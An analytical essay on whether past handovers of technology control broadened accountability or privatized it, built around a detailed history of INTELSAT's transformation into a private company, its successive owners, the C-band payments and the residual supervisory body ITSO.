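# Did past handovers of technology control broaden accountability or only privatize it?

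## What a handover changes and how accountability can be judged

A handover is the transfer of control over a technology from a government or consortium to another body, public or private. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments and international consortia have handed over technologies they had built or held in trust: communications satellites, Earth-imaging satellites, the internet's backbone and naming system, the Panama Canal, civilian nuclear power and uranium enrichment. Supporters of such a transfer tend to describe it as opening the technology up, while opponents tend to say that a public asset has passed into fewer hands. Part of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "control", which covers several things that can be transferred separately.

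Privatization, the transfer of an activity or its assets from public to private ownership, is the most debated kind of handover, and its terms are ambiguous too. In *The Meaning of Privatization*, the sociologist Paul Starr (1988) identified two contrasts behind most uses of "public": open versus closed, and the whole versus the part. Anyone can watch a public meeting, for example, and public health is the health of everybody. A service that leaves the state may become more secretive or start to serve some people at the expense of the rest, but it need not do either. Starr says he generally opposes privatization, but the distinction is equally useful to its defenders. A ministry can keep its accounts secret and favour one region, while a company with publicly traded shares in the United States is subject to the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

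Starr also defines privatization more narrowly than newspapers do. When the United States turned its Post Office into a public corporation in 1971, the service became more commercial but stayed in the public sector, so he does not count the change as privatization. It was still a handover in the sense above.

### Four things inside "control"

Suppose four countries around a shallow sea own a chain of buoys that warns of storm surges. A council of delegates from the four governments decides where the buoys go and what harbours pay for the warnings. An audit office inspects the council's books every year and reports to the four parliaments, which can dismiss the delegates. Every harbour pays the same flat fee, and any surplus goes back to the four treasuries.

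Ownership can change when nothing else does. Suppose a bank lent the council the money for the buoys. The bank then takes legal title to them in place of the debt and leases them back at a rent equal to the old loan payments. The owner is now private, but the council still decides, the parliaments can still dismiss it, and no harbour pays more than before.

Now leave the title with the four countries and let the council hand the siting of buoys to a committee of harbour masters and fishing crews. The committee answers to the same auditors and parliaments and, as it turns out, leaves every buoy where it was. This is a gain in participation, meaning a share in making decisions, and nothing else has moved. (Owning stock is something different. A small shareholder in the bank would own a sliver of the buoys and have no say over where they float.)

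In another version, the council keeps making the same decisions for the same harbours, but a treaty amendment abolishes the yearly audit and the parliaments' power of dismissal, so only accountability changes. In yet another, the auditors and parliaments keep all their powers, but the council replaces the flat fee with a charge for distance, and a small island harbour pays six times as much as the port of the capital. This changes only the distribution of benefits. A minister could correctly call the lease a privatization and the new committee a democratization, while a fishing crew on the island would notice only the new fee.

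Calls to "democratise" artificial intelligence are similarly ambiguous. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four different goals behind them: wider use, wider development, wider sharing of profits, and wider governance. According to a summary of the paper, people use the first three almost as synonyms for accessibility. But a service can reach more people without giving them any part in governing it.

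### What it takes to hold someone to account

Ownership and prices are usually recorded, but accountability is harder to define, partly because everyone is in favour of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the concept to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and deliberately narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organization whose conduct is at issue, and the forum is whoever receives the account, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

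Scholars dispute the last clause. Some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes accountability from giving out information without commitment. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it sounds too legal. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish anybody but still gets wrongs put right, and bad publicity can end a career, as it did for the European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. The consequences can also come from a third party. For example, when auditors expose waste, parliament may press the minister, who then presses the agency.

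A narrow definition of accountability is useful because it excludes transparency, consultation, participation and the giving of orders. Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a body can publish everything without having to face a particular forum that reads it and asks questions. Consultation and participation contribute to a decision before it is made, whereas an account is given afterwards. Giving orders is a form of control, but the person who takes the order need not explain anything. In the buoy network, a website with live data would be transparency, the committee of fishing crews would be participation, and the annual audit, backed by the threat of dismissal, would be accountability.

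Holding large organizations accountable presents two difficulties. Bovens calls one the problem of many eyes. A public body answers to several forums that apply different criteria, so it may satisfy a court but not a parliament. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for it. Both problems seem likely to be worse in a consortium of states, where every delegate can blame the others.

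Relationships that meet the yes-or-no definition of accountability can still vary in quality, and Bovens gives three standards for judging them: whether they let elected bodies steer those who hold power, whether they curb abuse, and whether they help the organization learn. These standards can conflict. Very strict democratic control may leave managers without initiative and the agency obsessed with rules, which is close to what advocates of privatization say about state monopolies. So whether a handover that cuts the number of forums is a loss depends on which forums went and whether the remaining ones can still question and punish those in power.

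Bovens was writing about public bodies, chiefly those of the European Union, but the definition doesn't require the actor to be public. A company can be obliged to explain itself to a regulator or a court, just as an agency can.

### Who has the right to ask

Bovens's definition leaves open who is entitled to be the forum. The political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) give two answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. In the delegation model, those in power answer to whoever entrusted them with it. In the participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. A national election satisfies both models because the voters who hand over the power also live under the laws. Across borders, the people who grant power and the people affected by it are different groups. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, above all the major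 financial powers. Its critics want it to answer to the poor people whose lives its loans alter, so the two sides can sincerely mean different forums when they talk about accountability.

Both models have problems. If delegation is the only test, accountability does not apply to bodies that nobody set up by delegation, such as multinational firms. A test based on who is affected has no limit, so anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. Grant and Keohane conclude that a workable system needs elements of both models.

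They also divide agents in the delegation model into those who carry out instructions and trustees, who have discretion and are judged by whether they use it for the purposes of the office. A custodian, a body that controls a technology on behalf of others and not only for its own gain, is usually closer to a trustee. It may properly refuse what its founders now want if that conflicts with the purpose they wrote down.

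As for the means, Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who calls to account | What those in charge stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within the organization | Career prospects |
| Supervisory | States, over the bodies they have set up | Freedom to act, or office |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, and in serious cases liberty |
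| Market | Investors and consumers | Sales, or access to cheap capital |
| Peer | Similar organizations | The cooperation of others |
| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige |

In the table's terms, a sale to shareholders appears to trade some forms of accountability for others. Supervision by member states and control through funding weaken or disappear, the courts remain, and market pressure becomes more important. Grant and Keohane doubt that the trade is even. Shareholders do hold managers to account, but they have little reason to object when the firm gains at the expense of outsiders. Consumer pressure works better on firms with a famous brand than on anonymous ones. Overall, Grant and Keohane judge that intergovernmental organizations (bodies created by treaty whose members are states) are generally more accountable than firms, although mainly to powerful states.

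That ranking comes from reasoning about the mechanisms. The one systematic comparison they report, by the One World Trust in 2003, scored seven non-governmental organizations, six firms and five multilateral organizations on eight criteria and found no significant difference between the types. Eighteen organizations are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to infer an organization's accountability from its legal form. Defenders of private ownership can add that a forum with one clear standard and a strong motive to apply it, such as investors watching returns, may do its narrow job better than a committee of governments with many purposes.

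### Leaving and complaining

Market accountability does not fit Bovens's definition well. A customer who switches supplier imposes a consequence, often a painful one, but does not question the supplier or hear an explanation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman gave two kinds of pressure the names still used for them. Exit is leaving an organization for a rival, and voice is complaining, voting or organizing within it. Loyalty keeps some people inside and complaining when they could have left.

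Hirschman was partly answering Milton Friedman, who wanted to give parents vouchers so that they could withdraw a child from a bad school instead of struggling through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman retorted that a naive person might think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them". Much of the argument over privatization repeats this exchange. Defenders say that a customer with a choice of suppliers has more power than a citizen with one vote among millions, and can use it without attending a meeting. Critics answer that a customer who leaves doesn't explain what went wrong, and that people with no rival supplier or no money cannot leave.

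Hirschman did not think that either exit or voice was always better. In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa retells his argument that an organization in a competitive market can do well by watching its sales, while a monopoly can do well by listening, since its members have nowhere to go and will build channels for complaint. The difficult cases fall between these two. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, buyers who switch only replace one another, and no firm has much reason to change. If the most dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the pressure that would have driven voice, and the officials left in charge may welcome hearing fewer complaints.

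Later theorists have disputed this. Schoppa discusses a 2017 formal model by William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, in which voice has force only when the speaker could credibly leave. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments, even Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad, so it hardly needed to complain. Schoppa accepts that easy exit gives power, but objects that the model assumes people are already organized, when being trapped is one of the things that gets them to organize. On this view, leaders respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and respond least when leaving is possible but difficult.

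Hirschman later thought he had underrated voice. He had treated exit as generally free and voice as taking time and effort, but for some people in some situations, taking part is a benefit in itself.

The main question for handovers is whether users can actually switch to another supplier, and which users can. The Wallenberg case suggests that a large customer may win terms by threatening to leave, and that small customers may never get the same terms. Timing also matters, because a transfer can abolish votes and seats on the day it takes effect, while rival suppliers may take years to appear, if any do.

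### The questions to put to each handover

Starr remarked that the meaning of privatization depends on the point of departure, and the same is true of every kind of handover. A secretive state monopoly sets a much lower standard of accountability for a new owner to beat than an open consortium of a hundred countries does. The following questions therefore need answers for both before and after the transfer.

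1. Who could appoint and remove the people in control? A seat on a board counts for little if the votes are weighted against it. The answer may also expire, because a change of control (a later sale or restructuring) can put new people in charge of a company whose first owners made the promises.
2. Who could see what they did? Published accounts are a start. A right to demand the contracts and put further questions is worth more.
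3. Who could penalize them? Courts, funders and customers with a real alternative all qualify. Sometimes governments keep a residual supervisor, a public body that stays on after a sale to see that the new owner keeps its promises, without running the system itself. What matters then is what the supervisor can do when the owner breaks one.
4. Who was served, and at what price? The new owner may have accepted a public service obligation, such as a duty to serve every country, as a condition of the transfer. Prices need some care, since a technology that was getting cheaper anyway would have become cheaper under the old controller as well.
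5. Where did the money go? This takes in the sale price, any subsidy that continued, the later profits, and the debts and liabilities that stayed with taxpayers. It also takes in the gains of incumbents, the firms or agencies already strong in the field when the handover took place, which may have been the only ones in a position to bid.

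## INTELSAT, from a treaty organization to four investment funds

In 1962 the United States decided to build a worldwide system of communications satellites and share control of it. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to find foreign partners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which presents the resulting organization as a possible model for governing advanced AI, found that other countries had put little pressure on the United States to share control. The US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It also expected that AT&T, left to itself, would build a monopoly that served only rich countries. COMSAT and its partners launched their first satellite in 1965 under interim agreements. In 1971, eighty-five countries agreed on a treaty creating a permanent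 body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or INTELSAT. By 2001 it had 148 members.

### One vote per country, and votes by traffic

In *Communication Breakdown?*, the legal scholar Katkin (2005) describes four levels of governance inside INTELSAT. The top level was the Assembly of Parties, where diplomats from every member state met every two years and each state had one vote. It set general policy and confirmed the Director General, who ran INTELSAT day to day. Each state also named a telecommunications company, usually the national post and telephone office, as its "signatory" to put up its share of the capital and deal with domestic users. The signatories had their own meeting, also with one vote each.

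The Board of Governors chose what to build and buy, allocated satellite capacity and set the rates. Votes on the Board were proportional to use of the system. In 1999, for example, 22 per cent of INTELSAT's traffic went to or from the United States, so COMSAT supplied about 22 per cent of the capital and had the same share of the ownership and votes. A small country could speak as an equal on general policy but had very little influence when the Board set prices.

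The American share had once been much larger. Forethought reports that the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964. Negotiators had estimated usage from international telephone traffic and from domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which brought in Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A cap on the votes of new members meant that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. In return, the allies got some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell after sixty days of deadlock to 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice the members settled most questions unanimously.

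The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's management of it after a transition that lasted until 1979. Between 1964 and 1999 the American share fell by nearly two thirds through renegotiation and the growth of other countries' traffic, which broadened control without selling any of the organization.

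INTELSAT's prices were more equal than its members' voting power. The treaty required it to charge every customer the same rate for each type of use. *Privatization of Satellite Cooperatives* (Frieden, 1996) explains that INTELSAT took this to mean it had to average its costs, so a call on a nearly empty route to a poor country paid the same satellite charge as a call across the North Atlantic. A country could also join with an ownership share as low as 0.05 per cent.

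Courts, however, had almost no power over INTELSAT. According to Katkin, its immunities stopped them from hearing lawsuits against it, demanding its documents or its employees' testimony, or seizing its assets to enforce a judgment. It also paid no national income tax. When a would-be competitor sued INTELSAT and COMSAT under American antitrust law, a federal appeals court upheld their immunity. In Grant and Keohane's terms, member states supervised INTELSAT closely, but it had hardly any legal accountability.

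Private signatories owned most of INTELSAT before it was privatized, while it was still controlled through a treaty. In 2000, 63 private signatories owned about 70 per cent of the equity, and 80 government agencies owned the other 30 per cent.

### How much of the monopoly was left

INTELSAT was the only wholesale provider of certain global satellite services in the 1970s and early 1980s. To protect that position, its treaty said that before a member set up a separate international system, INTELSAT had to find that the new system would not cause "significant economic harm" to its own. Katkin doubts that INTELSAT could have enforced a refusal, and INTELSAT approved regional systems, starting with western Europe's EUTELSAT in 1979.

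The United States broke the arrangement open. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate satellite systems. Two months later INTELSAT passed a resolution urging members to stay out of any rival transatlantic system, and 108 of its 109 members supported it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, authorized a rival anyway, and in 1988 the Connecticut company PanAmSat launched its first satellite over the Atlantic. An equal vote for each state had not restrained the one state that could do without the others. (INTELSAT never invoked its formal veto, which may say something about how much it trusted it.)

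In the same year AT&T completed the first transoceanic fibre-optic cable. By 1996, on American overseas routes, fibre carried three times as much switched voice traffic as satellites and six times as much private line traffic. By 1999 INTELSAT owned seventeen of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, the high orbit in which a satellite stays above one spot on the ground.

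INTELSAT had therefore lost its monopoly on the busy routes before the sale, but not for every customer, because the new competitors sought the more profitable business. Frieden reports that PanAmSat had revenue of $116.2 million in 1995, with 72.4 per cent coming from broadcast services and about 2 per cent from basic telephone service. Television networks could leave INTELSAT, but the telephone office of a poor country with no cable often couldn't.

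PanAmSat's founder, Rene Anselmo, disputed that INTELSAT served everybody. He told Congress that serving poor countries was a "golden opportunity" rather than a burden. He also complained that only the national telephone monopolies could use INTELSAT directly, whereas anyone with a ground station could use his satellites. Frieden replies that being willing to take over a route with little traffic is not the same as providing universal telephone service, which seems right. But Anselmo had a point about participation. Only states and their telephone companies had votes at INTELSAT, so a broadcaster in a country with a bad telephone company had no vote and no other way to take part.

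### Why competitors and management both wanted a sale

Competitors objected to the immunities, the tax exemption and who the signatories were. Hecker (2005), testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, explained in *Telecommunications* that many signatories also decided which satellite companies could enter their home markets. Part-owners of INTELSAT were therefore ruling on applications from its rivals. In 1997 Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill to privatize the organization, promising consumers lower prices, better service and more choice. The House passed it 403 to 16 in 1998, but the Senate did not take it up.

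INTELSAT's management opposed that bill but came to want privatization for itself. Its Director General, Conny Kullman, told Congress in 1998 that INTELSAT had to connect every point on the globe, charge without discrimination, and reach decisions by consensus among 143 parties and signatories, none of which its competitors had to do. It also could not sell services directly to end users. The Board of Governors later gave seven reasons for change. As Katkin reports them, they were:

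1. Prices could not follow the market, because of the cumbersome structure.
2. The owners' unlimited liability made commercial decisions too conservative.
3. Governance was slow and open to scrutiny by competitors.
4. INTELSAT had restricted access to stock markets for capital.
5. Each member's investment depended on its usage.
6. INTELSAT found it difficult to profit from its intellectual property.
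7. Governments determined its distribution channels.

Most of these are ordinary business complaints, and some are convincing. A company that must show its plans to its rivals before acting on them is at a disadvantage. But the third reason is also an objection to scrutiny, because the same procedures that exposed the plans to competitors exposed them to the member states.

Frieden was suspicious of the agreement between INTELSAT's management and its competitors, because he thought they wanted different things from privatization. Management wanted freedom from the duty to average costs and connect everyone, while competitors wanted to split INTELSAT into companies too small to dominate them. He thought American officials had reasoned that a change must be sensible if both sides asked for one. He argued that INTELSAT could get most of the flexibility it needed by operating like a corporation,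 without a change of ownership.

The rich members had also lost interest in the arrangement. Competition in developed countries forced INTELSAT to cut its prices, and the equal-price rule extended the cuts to developing countries, where Forethought judges that prices would otherwise have been much higher. The rule thus worked well for poor members but helped to lose the support of the rich members, who could end it. The end of the Cold War had meanwhile removed much of the American motive for paying for satellite service to win friends abroad.

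### The ORBIT Act and the transfer of 2001

INTELSAT began privatizing before Congress acted. In 1998 it spun off some of its satellites into a Dutch company, New Skies, and in 1999 its Assembly of Parties resolved to turn the rest into a private corporation. The State Department and some legislators warned Congress that a unilateral American law was now unnecessary and might do harm. Congress still passed the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act in March 2000.

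The Act required the successor to be an ordinary corporation under the laws of a single country, with no immunities and no preferential treatment in the assignment of orbital positions. No surviving treaty body could own shares in it. The signatories would own the company on the first day, so the Act also required a public offering soon afterwards to dilute their stake.

Congress barred INTELSAT from expanding its American services until it met these criteria. If INTELSAT missed the deadlines, it risked losing the American market for everything except basic telephone service and occasional television. In return for compliance, the Act lifted the ban on its offering domestic services in the United States. The European Commission worried that the law might conflict with American trade commitments, but GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) found that no dispute arose, because INTELSAT complied with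 the Act.

In November 2000 the Assembly of Parties unanimously approved the terms. It had chosen to privatize before the Act existed, with strong encouragement from the US government, so the Act's threat probably affected the terms more than the decision to privatize.

On 18 July 2001, INTELSAT transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets, which one newspaper valued at $3 billion, to a Bermuda holding company called Intelsat Ltd. (Only the treaty organization's name is written in capitals.) A Delaware subsidiary held most of the licences, which were issued by the FCC. The treaty organization continued as ITSO, a small supervisory body without satellites. The treaty amendments needed ratification by two thirds of the members and came into force on 30 November 2004, more than three years after the transfer.

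At this stage the owners had barely changed. INTELSAT's investors received shares in proportion to their investments, and by GAO's count former signatories held 86.1 per cent of the new company. They had lost the Assembly, the equal vote and the treaty duties that went with their shares. But the company now paid taxes and answered to courts and a national regulator, which INTELSAT had never done.

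### The public offering that Congress waived

The offering was supposed to complete the privatization. The ORBIT Act called for the shares to be listed on a major stock exchange with transparent and effective securities regulation, which would have spread ownership and given outsiders some view of the company's affairs.

The first deadline was 1 October 2001. Congress and the FCC, which cited poor market conditions, repeatedly extended it, eventually to 30 June 2005. Intelsat filed for an offering in March 2004 and withdrew the filing in late May. On 16 August it announced that it would sell itself to four private equity funds, firms that buy whole companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, to sell them later at a profit. GlobalCapital's *Intelsat Takes Out Super-Fast Dividend Deal* names them as Apax Partners, Apollo Management, Madison Dearborn Partners and Permira. Shareholders approved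 the sale in October by a 99 per cent majority.

The law required a public offering, so Congress amended it on 25 October 2004 to make a private sale possible. The amendment let Intelsat skip the offering and the listing if it substantially diluted the former signatories' stake in another way. The private sale closed on 28 January 2005, and in April the FCC ruled that the sale satisfied the Act.

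The waiver suited the aim of separating Intelsat from its old owners, since a complete buyout removes them more thoroughly than a listing would. But it also gave up the dispersed ownership and stock exchange disclosure that the original text had promised. Congress was flexible about who the new owners could be, but even after the sale, the Act barred the former signatories, singly or together, from regaining a controlling interest. Katkin points to a possible geopolitical reason. In 2002 and 2003, Pentagon officials had objected to using commercial satellites that countries such as Iraq and Iran partly owned.

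The buyers paid $3 billion in cash and took on $2 billion of debt. Much of that debt seems to have been only a few days old, since Intelsat had sold $2.55 billion of notes on 24 January, four days before closing. As is usual in a leveraged buyout, the purchased company carried much of the debt.

Most of the cash presumably went to the former signatories, who still held 76.6 per cent of the shares in May 2004, according to GAO. The largest shareholder, with 21.8 per cent, was COMSAT, which by then belonged to the defence company Lockheed Martin, never a signatory itself. If the buyers divided the $3 billion by shareholding, Lockheed Martin received about $650 million, and a country with the old minimum share of 0.05 per cent received about $1.5 million. That is a fair return on investment by the usual standard, but it included nothing for a seat in the Assembly, because nobody had ever put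 a price on one.

### Five more changes of ownership

Within days of completing the financing, Intelsat took out a $300 million dividend deal. GlobalCapital reports that the deal rattled bondholders, but that lenders had known it was possible because the loan documents allowed it. The lenders had given up their right to object when they signed those documents, and the former member states no longer had one.

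The FCC (2013) recorded the later changes of owner in its reports to Congress. The sequence below also includes the bankruptcy and the most recent sale.

| Date | New owners | How they came in |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | Former signatories (86.1%) and other investors | Shares in proportion to investment |
| January 2005 | Four private equity funds | Buyout for $3 billion in cash plus $2 billion of debt |
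| After FCC approval in December 2007 | BC Partners, a British investment firm | Purchase from the four funds |
| April 2013 | Stock market investors, for about 19% | The company's first public offering |
| February 2022 | Mainly unsecured bondholders | Debt exchanged for 95% of the shares |
| July 2025 | SES, a Luxembourg satellite company | Purchase for $3.1 billion in cash |

The public offering came more than eleven years after its first deadline, and by then it had little to do with the ORBIT Act. Owen Kurtin, a lawyer who has worked in the satellite and private equity industries, wrote in Satellite Today that Intelsat had hoped to raise about $1.75 billion but raised $347.8 million.

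The shares were worth so little because of Intelsat's debt, which had reached almost $15 billion by 2020. *Why satellite communications company Intelsat filed for bankruptcy* (Pressman, 2020) traces the debt to a series of private equity owners who borrowed to make acquisitions and pay dividends. Kurtin estimates that servicing it cost about $1 billion a year. Annual revenue was roughly $2 billion, and the interest used up roughly all the profit left before tax and depreciation. In his account, investors loaded Intelsat with debt because its income was so dependable, not because it was in trouble.

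Some of that borrowing paid for Intelsat's 2006 merger with PanAmSat, the rival whose arrival had started the argument over Intelsat's privileges. Kurtin himself says it is almost impossible to work out how much value the owners and insiders extracted, and he credits private equity with bringing capital and better management to the satellite industry as a whole. It is far from clear that a listing in 2001 would have prevented the debt, since listed companies can borrow heavily too, but it would have given Intelsat outside shareholders while the debt built up.

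Intelsat filed for bankruptcy on 13 May 2020. It said it could not both service its debt and pay the upfront costs of moving its customers off part of the radio spectrum, as a new FCC plan required. In December 2021 the court confirmed a reorganization plan that cut the debt to about $7 billion and eliminated the existing shareholders' stakes. SES agreed to buy the company in April 2024 and completed the purchase on 17 July 2025 (SES, 2025), almost exactly 24 years after the satellites left the treaty organization.

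### Who had supplied the spectrum

The FCC plan that pushed Intelsat into bankruptcy also made it valuable again. Satellite companies used a range of frequencies called the C-band to deliver programmes to American broadcasters and cable systems, and the FCC wanted part of it for 5G mobile networks. Operators that cleared the lower 300 megahertz could recover their reasonable costs and also earn accelerated relocation payments, which the FCC says are not based on cost and reward an operator for moving early.

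Intelsat expected to spend $1.6 to $1.7 billion up front and was eligible for up to $4.87 billion in these incentives. The FCC validated the first phase of the work in *Expanding Flexible Use of the 3.7 to 4.2 GHz Band* (2021), and Intelsat announced after finishing the rest that it would receive nearly $3.7 billion. Kurtin describes the incentives as money that would otherwise have gone to the US Treasury. The argument for them is that the public got the frequencies sooner, and that operators might have moved slowly without a reward. The reward for clearing part of one band in one country came close to the $5 billion that the funds had paid for the whole company in 2005.

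A second round of clearing has begun under the new owner, SES. In July 2026 the FCC ordered another 160 megahertz cleared. Forrester's *C-band* (2026) reports that SES can receive about $5.6 billion in incentives if it meets deadlines in 2030 and 2031. That is 89 per cent of the incentive fund, according to Advanced Television's *FCC explains C-band incentives* (2026), and it covers both SES's own fleet and the one it bought.

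Any claim the former members had on this money would rest on the registrations they had supplied, which included C-band frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that registers orbital positions and frequencies, deals only with governments. For decades the United States had filed INTELSAT's registrations there on its behalf, and the union kept them apart from ordinary American ones. According to an FCC order (2020), these registrations, known as the "Common Heritage", passed to the United States in 2001 as part of the privatization. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) still treats them as a resource of the member states, whose interest is meant to be protected if Intelsat gives the frequencies up, misuses them or goes bankrupt.

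But the payments were for clearing frequencies inside the United States, and most of INTELSAT's satellites had been over the oceans, which Katkin notes left them badly placed for domestic American service. Intelsat entered that market by buying the North American satellites of Loral, a bankrupt operator whose customers included CBS and Fox, for $961 million in March 2004. It bought PanAmSat two years later. Both fleets came with licences unrelated to the treaty.

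Most of the American C-band money was probably for assets that Intelsat had bought, and a smaller part for assignments from the member states. The exact division is unknown, since the incentive was a single sum for the whole company, and thirteen of INTELSAT's seventeen satellites did serve the United States in 1999. The charge that Intelsat was paid $4.87 billion for giving up the members' common heritage is therefore too strong. A weaker complaint is that former signatories gave up the Loral satellites too. They still owned about three quarters of Intelsat when it bought those satellites, and they sold them to the funds ten months later along with everything else, though it's hard to blame them for failing to foresee 5G.

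### Did competition serve customers better than votes?

Defenders of the sale can accept nearly all of this and still think it was worthwhile. In their view, customers never needed an Assembly of Parties, only low prices and other providers they could switch to, and how investors treat one another's money concerns only the investors.

There is good evidence that customers were doing well around the time of the buyout. Satellite Today's *Merger Talk Dominates Hearing on ORBIT Act* (2005) quotes Daniel Goldberg, the head of New Skies, telling a House subcommittee about large excess capacity, sharply falling prices and satellite usage at historic lows. Witnesses at the hearing wanted Congress to make mergers easier, so he had a motive to make the market look bad, but his testimony that prices were low is still fairly believable because he was a seller.

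It is unclear whether the privatization of INTELSAT caused them. In 2004 GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six scholars and lawyers about access to markets outside the United States. All five companies said access had improved. Most of those interviewed credited the World Trade Organization's telecommunications agreements and the general trend towards privatizing national telephone companies. Many said the ORBIT Act had had little or no effect and that access was already improving when Congress passed it. One company disagreed, arguing that cutting the ownership tie between national telephone companies and Intelsat had encouraged those companies to consider other suppliers.

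This finding supports competition more than it supports this particular sale. Trade agreements and the privatization of national telephone companies both opened markets, and the latter is a point in favour of private ownership in general. The evidence is limited, because GAO conducted only eleven interviews, asked whether sellers could enter markets rather than what users paid, and finished its fieldwork before the funds took over. Some of the companies added that telephone companies tended to stay with Intelsat out of habit or because switching would mean replacing expensive ground equipment, so leaving was not always easy even where rivals existed.

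The order of events supports the same conclusion. PanAmSat and the first fiber-optic ocean cables arrived in 1988, thirteen years before the transfer, and INTELSAT was already cutting its prices while it was a treaty organization. During those years, the equal-price rule, which poor countries' governments had helped write, gave their customers the benefit of competition even on routes that no competitor served. After 2001, the company's remaining duties to those customers depended on contracts and on ITSO.

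Fewer satellite operators now compete with one another. The operators that GAO asked to comment on its draft report were Intelsat, PanAmSat, New Skies and SES Americom, an American arm of SES. In 2006 SES took over New Skies and Intelsat absorbed PanAmSat, and since SES bought Intelsat in 2025, all four have belonged to one company. A broadcaster that left INTELSAT for PanAmSat in the 1990s was therefore an Intelsat customer again by 2006 and is now an SES customer. Many users can still turn to fibre or newer low-orbit satellite networks, so the mergers do not prove that prices have risen. But the defence of privatization now depends on those alternatives, and a user who has neither can no longer fall back on a government with a vote over Intelsat's rates.

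## The treaty bodies left to supervise the satellite companies

INTELSAT's poorer members feared that a private owner would lose interest in countries with little traffic. When the satellites went to Intelsat Ltd. in 2001, the member states therefore kept their treaty organization, now abbreviated ITSO, as a residual supervisor. ITSO still has an Assembly of Parties and a Director General, but the members abolished the Board of Governors, which had set the rates. In 2005 Katkin counted four professional employees, working from an office inside Intelsat's headquarters. ITSO now has 149 member states, none of which pays to belong.

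### Three promises and a contract

The amended treaty sets out three core principles for the company. Intelsat must maintain global connectivity and coverage, serve its "lifeline" customers (those in poor or badly connected countries that depended heavily on INTELSAT), and give everyone access to its satellites without discrimination. Since a treaty binds states, not companies, ITSO and Intelsat also signed a contract, the Public Services Agreement, in which Intelsat accepted the three principles as its public service obligations.

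These obligations are less demanding than they sound. Intelsat fulfils the duty of global coverage if it offers capacity on at least one satellite over each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Ocean regions, so that any country can reach any other. With the thirty satellites it had in 2005, Intelsat would probably do that anyway. Access without discrimination means a fair opportunity to use the system, but not an equal price. INTELSAT's equal-price rule ended with the sale, and Intelsat can generally charge as much as customers in each market will pay.

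The contract forbids Intelsat to refuse a country service except on commercial grounds. This mattered because the company had become subject to American law, and three of the lifeline countries (North Korea, Sudan and Zimbabwe) were under American trade sanctions. Katkin found that the US Treasury exempted basic telecommunications from those sanctions, and he thought it unlikely that any country would lose its connection. But Congress could change the law, and ITSO could not prevent it.

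According to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), a working paper for the member states, Conny Kullman signed the contract for both sides. He signed for the treaty organization as its Director General, a post he lost moments later, and for the company as its chief executive. ITSO cites this to show that 143 governments had settled the terms and the signatories had not bargained over them. It also means that nobody who would later have to supervise Intelsat signed the contract they would rely on.

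### What a frozen price was worth

Lifeline customers got their own contract with Intelsat, which generally held their prices at pre-sale levels for twelve years, until 2013, and required them to commit to only one year at a time. In November 2000 the Assembly listed 69 countries that qualified because they had annual income per person below $755 or fewer than three telephone lines per hundred people. Another 27 countries or locations qualified because they had no affordable alternative to INTELSAT, and 14 more did so for particular links. Bolivia, with an income per person of $950, did not meet the income test.

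A price freeze is valuable if prices are going to rise, but satellite prices had been falling for decades. Suppose a telephone company in a lifeline country paid $1,000 a month for a circuit in 2001. The table compares that frozen price with a market price that falls by 4 per cent a year and one that rises by 4 per cent a year. The FCC assumed 4 per cent as the minimum annual decline in the unit cost of satellite service.

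| Year | Frozen price | Market price falling 4% a year | Market price rising 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2005 | $1,000 | $849 | $1,170 |
| 2009 | $1,000 | $721 | $1,369 |
| 2013 | $1,000 | $613 | $1,601 |

In the rising market, the freeze saves the company about $600 a month by 2013. In the falling market it saves nothing, and a company that cannot negotiate a lower price pays 63 per cent more than the market price. Under INTELSAT's equal-price rule, the same company would have got the lower price without negotiating.

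Katkin recognized this problem but thought that other protections made up for it. The FCC made Intelsat cut its price for telephone capacity by at least 4 per cent a year on American routes that no other carrier served. That was a real benefit, but it did not cover routes with neither end in the United States, such as Chad to France. ITSO also negotiated a pricing index with Intelsat, which its Director General described in 2004 as a guarantee that lifeline customers would pay market prices "under certain conditions". Those talks, which took months, are the best evidence that ITSO could win something for poor countries. ITSO held them while the lifeline contracts were in force and it had its own money.

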